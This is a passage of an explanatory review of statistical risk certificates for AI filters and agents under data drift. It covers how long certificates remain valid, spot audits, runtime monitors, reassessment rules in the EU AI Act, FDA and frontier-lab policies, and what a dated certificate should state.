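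Another set of tests did create drift by sorting the questions, for example by putting easy ones before hard ones. Across 160 streams in 16 settings, Conformal Selective Acting had no violations, compared with 135 for the adaptive rule and 131 for SAOCP. But it released no answers in nine settings, while the other two methods released some in every setting. These nine settings contradict Khosravi and Huo's claim that only their method both met the limit and kept releasing answers in every setting. They argue elsewhere that refusal is correct when no threshold is safe.

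The count of violations in the mathematics test is also hard to interpret. With a limit of 40%, the running failure rate peaked at 57.7% for Conformal Selective Acting and 53.2% for the adaptive rule, yet the published results list no violations for Conformal Selective Acting and 20 out of 20 for the adaptive rule. In this test, a violation meant exceeding the theorem's looser bound, which depends on how many answers a method has released. With a limit of 20%, Conformal Selective Acting released only about 170 of 4,000 answers, fewer than the 500 that the count leaves out.

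Labeling adds further work. The adaptive rule can treat a blocked reply as a success without asking reviewers, but Conformal Selective Acting needs verdicts on withheld answers too, because without them it can't determine whether a laxer threshold would be safe. An automatic check can supply these verdicts quickly, taking under a millisecond per answer in one test, but human reviewers would have to read many replies that no user ever sees.

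Khosravi and Huo therefore also tested checking only a random sample of answers. When they checked one answer in ten instead of all, the first certificate took 705 cases instead of 70, and the share of answers released fell from 92.8% to 46.7%. The average failure rate stayed below the 40% limit, but violations occurred in six of 20 repetitions instead of one.

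## When a certificate should lapse and how it is renewed

A static certificate has no end date because its formula contains no time. To give it one, the company has to assume a limit on how fast the risk can rise. Let U be the certified upper bound and v the fastest rise per day. After t days the risk is at most U + vt, which reaches the limit α when

t = (α − U) / v

Suppose the company assumes that the filter's risk rises by at most 0.05 percentage points a day. Hoeffding's bound of 7.7% leaves 2.3 points of slack, so the certificate lasts about 45 days. The exact bound, computed from the same labels, is 5.9%, which leaves 4.1 points of slack and lets the certificate last about 82 days.

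A certificate's term starts when users send the requests, which may be well before anyone signs the certificate. If the company collected its 2,000 replies evenly over 30 days, they were 15 days old on average by the end of that period. If reviewers then took another 14 days, the certificate has 53 of its 82 days left when it is issued.

The table assumes an observed failure rate of 5% throughout. A larger sample extends the certificate's lifetime only a little, because even a perfect estimate of a 5% risk leaves 5 points of slack, which last 100 days.

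| Labelled replies | Exact upper bound | Lifetime (days) | Labels per day of lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.4% | 33 | 6 |
| 2,000 | 5.9% | 82 | 24 |
| 20,000 | 5.3% | 95 | 211 |
| 200,000 | 5.1% | 98 | about 2,000 |

A good filter often fails when it is tested on small, frequent samples, even though such samples seem to take the least work. With 200 replies, a filter passes only if it has at most 12 failures, and a filter with a true risk of 5% exceeds that about one time in five.

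Each renewal also adds a new chance of a false certificate. If the company wants a 95% probability that all certificates in a year are true, it can issue five certificates with an error probability of 1% each. The exact bound for 100 failures then rises to about 6.2%, and each certificate lasts 75 days, so five just cover the year. This assumes that each new sample has about 5% failures.

Renewal gets harder as the filter gets worse. At an observed failure rate of 8%, the bound is 9.1% and the certificate lasts 19 days, but reviewers need a month to label the next 2,000 replies. The company must then hire more reviewers, tighten the filter or accept periods without a valid certificate. In *Available Guardrails*, the number of cases needed per group similarly rises from 450 to 13,407 as the true error rate approaches the limit.

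Tightening the filter makes the certificate last longer but blocks more harmless replies. If a stricter threshold would have produced 50 failures in the calibration set instead of 100, the bound falls to 3.2% and the lifetime grows to about 137 days, provided that the assumed speed also holds for the stricter filter.

### What audits can show about the speed

The expiry date is only as reliable as the assumed speed v, which nobody can verify in advance. The error probability δ doesn't cover a mistake in v.

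Audits can test the assumed rate of increase afterwards. Suppose the company labels 2,000 fresh random replies when the first certificate runs out and again finds 100 failures. With 95% confidence, the risk rose by at most 1.1 points between the two samples, or 0.014 points a day on average, so the assumption of 0.05 was cautious for that period.

Shorter periods are harder to check. At 67 labels a day, two successive weeks give about 470 labels each, and chance alone can make their failure rates differ by more than 2 points. A weekly comparison can therefore rule out only speeds above about 0.33 points a day, which is more than six times the assumed speed. It would also miss a rise that reversed within the week.

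By the argument from two histories, no audit can bound how fast the risk will change tomorrow. Past speeds are some guide. The miss rate of the image detector RINE rose by about 35 points in under three years, or around 0.035 points a day, which is slower than the company assumed. But an expiry date that assumes steady drift gives no protection against a sudden change, such as the release of a new image generator.

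The company can reserve part of the slack for one such jump. If it reserves 2 points, the remaining 2.1 points last 42 days. It can also end the certificate early if a monitor sounds an alarm.

An audit of randomly chosen replies does give a valid bound for the period they came from, as in the power-grid audit.

### Decay at a stipulated rate

Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, builds the loss of confidence into the certificate itself. The proposal concerns AI agents that trade, sign contracts and hire other agents. Three tests score an agent on how well it follows constraints, resists invented facts and adjusts its position in ethical dilemmas. The lowest result determines the agent's tier, and each tier has a budget ceiling. After certification, every score shrinks with time t:

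effective score = e^(−λt) × certified score

When the effective score falls below a tier's threshold, the agent loses that tier until it passes a new test. Baxi gives no value for λ and no data to estimate it from.

The reply filter has a certified success rate of 94.1%, and the required rate is 90%. With exponential decay at λ = 0.00054 per day, the certificate would lapse after about 82 days. The certified rate falls by 0.051 percentage points on the first day and 0.049 on the last, so a straight line would give nearly the same result. With either form, the user still has to guess how fast the rate falls.

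The shape of the decay curve matters more over longer periods. Exponential decay is fastest at the start, although Baxi describes it as slow at first and faster later. With λ = 0.01 per day, a score loses 26% of its original value in the first 30 days and 1.3% between days 300 and 330. A high score also loses more points than a low one, and Baxi gives no reason for this.

The proposal adds random spot audits. At each time step, the chance of an audit is 1 − e^(−μs), where s is the time since the agent's last audit. With daily steps and μ = 0.001, half of all agents would be audited within about 37 days. Because the timing is random, operators can't prepare an agent for a known date, as they could with a fixed expiry date. Higher tiers have a larger μ, so they are audited more often.

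A change to the agent's weights or architecture also voids its certificate immediately. Only the decay and the spot audits guard against a change in the agent's customers, because that change does not void the certificate.

The accompanying theorems do little to show whether the decay rate λ is right. One caps the total penalties an agent can owe at its tier's budget, which follows from the budget rule at any decay rate. Another states that the economy's average robustness, weighted by financial exposure, never falls as the economy grows. An economy of one agent with unchanged contracts is a counterexample, because the average is defined using decayed scores and so falls every day until the next test.

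### A certificate limited to a stated domain

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, tie a certificate to conditions instead of a date. They borrow from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion working hours. Their scheme has two stages:

1. A public authority sets the risk limit and the domain, which is the range of variation in inputs that the certificate will cover.
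2. The developer tests the system by sampling within that domain, without access to its internal workings, and receives a certificate if the upper bound on the failure rate is within the limit.

They think the authority should set the limit publicly before the test, because the acceptable level of risk is a value judgement that no engineering test can determine.

During use, a runtime monitor checks for conditions outside the system's operating domain. If a car's camera encounters weather that the tests did not include, the monitor can trigger a fallback, such as bringing the car to a safe state. The developer must recertify after a material update to the system or a change in its operating domain. Levy and Perl also state that a material shift in the environment immediately invalidates the certified failure rate.

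Their worked example is an automatic emergency brake. The total risk is approximately a weighted sum over conditions:

ω_1 · P(failure in condition 1) + ω_2 · P(failure in condition 2) + …

Each exposure weight ω is the estimated share of driving time in which the condition occurs. The conditions can overlap, so the weights may add up to more than 1. Levy and Perl name glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise but give no measured rates for them. The figures below are invented to show how the budget works with a limit of 1 failure per billion hours.

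| Condition | Failures per billion hours in that condition | Weight at certification | Contribution | Weight two years later | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 2 | 10% | 0.2 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Scratched lens | 30 | 1% | 0.3 | 2% | 0.6 |
| Sensor noise | 0.4 | 100% | 0.4 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 0.9 | | 1.2 |

The cars have aged, and twice as many now have scratched lenses. The network and its failure rate in each condition have not changed, but the overall failure rate is now a fifth above the limit. The runtime monitor raises no alarm because scratches are within the certified domain. The filter's risk rose in the same way when hard requests became more common.

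The remedy is to certify the network for a range of weights and measure the actual weights in use. With these figures, the budget holds until scratched lenses account for 1.33% of driving time, a share that a fleet operator could track without new safety tests. Recertification should use the new weights, because the unchanged network would pass again under the old ones.

### The price of one in a billion

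A more basic problem is the number of trials required. To show with 99% confidence that a failure rate is at most p, a tester who sees no failures needs n independent trials, where (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.01. If p is one in a billion, n is about 4.6 billion. A single failure would raise that number.

Levy and Perl propose using Hoeffding's inequality and note that a developer can compute the required sample size from it in advance, but they do not give the number. Even with no failures, the margin √(ln 100 / 2n) has to be at most one in a billion, which requires about 2.3 × 10^18 trials. At a million trials a second, that many would take roughly 73,000 years, whereas 4.6 billion would take about 77 minutes. Hoeffding's margin is therefore too wide to be useful for very rare failures.

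The testing method RoMA is designed to avoid counting rare failures. It generates many slightly altered versions of each test image and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each version. If these confidences follow a normal distribution, possibly after a transformation, RoMA uses the fitted curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would cross a threshold. An extension averages the results over many images and adds Hoeffding's margin to account for the choice of images, so it again requires 2.3 × 10^18 samples.

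The normal curve is also hard to trust so far from the mean. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to about six standard deviations, where an ordinary sample has no data to check the fit. In one comparison on altered text, the method estimated a robustness of 94.44% when the exact figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for most purposes, but it is 1.7 million times the aviation limit. On text with typing errors, the confidences often fail the test for normality, and then the formal guarantee no longer holds. The reply filter could well have the same problem.

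The certificate would also not account for pedestrians the network misses in unaltered images, because the method starts from images that the network classifies correctly. The limit is per hour of driving, while the test counts altered images, so someone has to convert one into the other.

Levy and Perl did not certify a real system, but they name doing so as a priority for later work. Separating the public choice of a limit from the technical test, as they do, is useful at less extreme limits. At a limit of 10%, 2,000 labels are plenty, and the company can repeat the test several times a year.

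### Certificates that must keep passing

Instead of setting an expiry date, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, recompute a certificate continually and let the system answer only while it passes. At each step their controller does the following:

1. It compares recent unlabelled inputs with old ones and estimates how likely it is that the data show covariate shift, concept shift, a shift in one subgroup, or none.
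2. It picks random cases from the latest 1,024 whose labels can have arrived, and buys their labels.
3. It adds an allowance for sampling error to the failure rate among these cases, which gives an upper bound on the risk over that window.
4. If the bound is within the limit, it chooses a cheap action, such as recalibrating the model's stated confidence or doing nothing.
5. If the bound is above the limit, the system stops answering or hands cases to people. The controller then restores an earlier model or schedules retraining.

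The controller requests 8 labels in quiet periods, 32 when signs of drift are strong or the bound is close to the limit, and 64 when the bound is above the limit. Rollback and retraining have waiting periods of 400 and 800 steps, so a run of bad readings cannot trigger them repeatedly.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is at least as high as the window's true average loss at every step. The proof requires random sampling within the window, but it needs no assumption about drift because the window's 1,024 cases are a fixed population. The guarantee does not cover the next case, which is outside that population.

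In the experiments the risk limit was 20%, δ was 5% and labels arrived 50 steps late. One stream contained tissue images from different hospitals. The cost column uses fixed units, with 12 for each retraining, 0.05 for each label and 0.3 for each step of abstention.

| Response to drift, tissue images | Steps with risk above the limit | Steps to recover after drift | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
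| Alarm only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 9 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Constant adaptation without labels | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Controller without the certificate | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Controller with the certificate | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

On DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and other pictures of objects, the full controller exceeded the limit for one step, compared with 11 steps without the certificate and 63 with alarms only. Taken at face value, these results show that the certificate prevented most violations but raised the cost by about a third.

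The published figures are inconsistent. Recovery time is the number of steps from the start of drift until the risk first returns to the limit. Each of those steps should also count as a step above the limit, so a recovery time of 62 and a count of zero steps above the limit cannot both be right under the stated definitions.

The reported results also seem inconsistent with the published bound. With 64 labels, the formula adds at least 31 percentage points for sampling error. The bound would then exceed the 20% limit even if all 64 answers were correct, and the system would never be allowed to answer. Yet Lamaakal and colleagues report that the controller intervened in only 10% of the steps in which the risk was already within the limit. Under the formula, passing at step 1,000 would require about 370 labels with no errors, out of a total budget of 3,000. The experiments probably used more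 labels per check or a tighter bound than the paper describes, so they are weak evidence for the method as published.

The rule works with larger samples and fewer checks. Suppose the company tests the filter on 2,000 new replies each month and divides δ = 5% among twelve tests. With 100 failures in a month, the bound is 6.4%, below the 10% limit. The filter switches to a much stricter threshold whenever the monthly bound exceeds 10% or no result arrives. Without the second condition, a company that stopped labelling would keep its old certificate. Each bound describes the past month, and extending it to the next month still requires an assumption about how fast the distribution changes, as does the margin for a window of recent data.

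### Rules on reassessment

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change made after the system is on the market that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in that first assessment.

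A change in the data alone doesn't meet this definition, because the system stays the same. If a recruitment tool starts to receive applications from a different group of people, its provider need not repeat the assessment for that reason. The Act deals with such changes through post-market monitoring under Article 72, which requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and to check that the system still complies. If someone notices a rise in failures, the provider can therefore be obliged to act.

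The Act limits certificates from outside assessors to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for other high-risk uses. Most of those other uses need only the provider's own assessment, which has no expiry date. The outside assessors' certificates attest to compliance with the Act's requirements, so their lifetimes are not estimates of how long a failure rate will hold. At the speed of change assumed for the filter, the failure rate could rise by 73 percentage points in four years.

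The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Levy and Perl point out that neither the Act nor the main American and Chinese frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Without such a limit, nobody can calculate the slack on which an expiry date depends.

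In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get changes authorised in advance. Under its December 2024 guidance, the maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, the protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission. For example, a plan could let a maker retrain scan-reading software on images from new hospitals and release the updated version if it passes a stated test.

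Such a plan makes renewal quicker, because the test and its pass mark are already settled. But it covers only changes to the device. New patients or scanners do not by themselves require a new submission, even if they raise the error rate, though the maker may have to report or correct the resulting problems under other rules.

Developers of the most capable AI models have also tied reassessment to changes in the model. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, meaning training computation adjusted for better algorithms, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for tests after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. These tests looked for dangerous capabilities, and their timing depended on how much the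 model had changed, so a shift in what users ask would not have triggered one. Both companies have since revised their rules.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a proposal from the US Department of Defense and its research partner MITRE. It makes continued assurance depend on whether the system still operates within its defined scope, still works and still has acceptable risks. Under the proposal, operators should monitor the system for data drift, among other things, and must reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever they identify a risk they may not have anticipated.

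Under the last condition, a change in data alone can lead to reassessment. The framework leaves the interval and exact triggers to each system's assurance plan, so a plan with a five-year interval and no drift threshold could still comply. The framework is a proposal and does not bind the department. The expiry formula could set the interval, and a limit on exposure weights could serve as a trigger.

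### What a dated certificate should state

In *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) recommend showing every certificate in use with the definition of the loss, the target distribution, the risk level, what the privacy guarantee protects, and the time of the last calibration. They certify systems that answer from retrieved documents, and the test results they use for this come from several organisations that share only noisy counts.

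The target distribution can differ from the calibration data even on the first day, so Akter and colleagues' certificate adds a two-part allowance for the difference. The first part compares each organisation's share of the calibration data with its intended share in use, and anyone can compute it. If two organisations each supplied half the data but will account for 60% and 40% of use, this part is 10 percentage points. The second part covers drift within each organisation. Akter and colleagues call it a declared parameter unless an independent audit sample supports it, and none of the drift values in their experiments came from such an audit.

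The penalty soon becomes too large for certification. If the limit on errors among accepted answers is 10% and half of all answers are accepted, a total penalty above 5 percentage points rules out a certificate even when every accepted answer is correct. In tests, the 10% limit never produced a certificate, while a 20% limit produced one for one set of questions in all 200 trials without privacy noise. A certificate that doesn't state its target distribution avoids this penalty only by leaving unclear where it applies.

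A certificate should also separate what the company measured from what it assumed. The filter's 5.9% bound comes from data and has a known error probability. The expiry date also depends on an assumption about how fast the data distribution changes, whose error probability is unknown. If the company collected its pilot replies in June 2026, the certificate could read as follows.

| Item | Entry for the reply filter |
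|---|---|
| System | Filter version 1 at its launch threshold, screening replies from chatbot version 1 |
| Loss | 1 if the filter lets through a reply that reviewers judge harmful under the June 2026 policy, otherwise 0 |
| Reference distribution | Random pilot replies from 1 to 30 June 2026, of which 10% answered hard requests |
| Evidence | 100 failures in 2,000 replies |
| Measured result | Reference risk at most 5.9%, by the exact binomial bound with δ = 5% |
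| Target distribution | Public traffic after launch |
| Assumption about change | Risk rises by at most 0.05 percentage points a day from mid-June, with no jumps |
| Conclusion | Current risk at most 10% until 5 September 2026, if the assumption holds |
| Earlier end | A new filter, chatbot or review policy; hard requests above 20% of traffic; an alarm from the monitor |
| Action on expiry | Switch to the stricter threshold until a fresh random sample passes |
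| Not covered | Separate limits for rare, severe failures; languages absent from the pilot |
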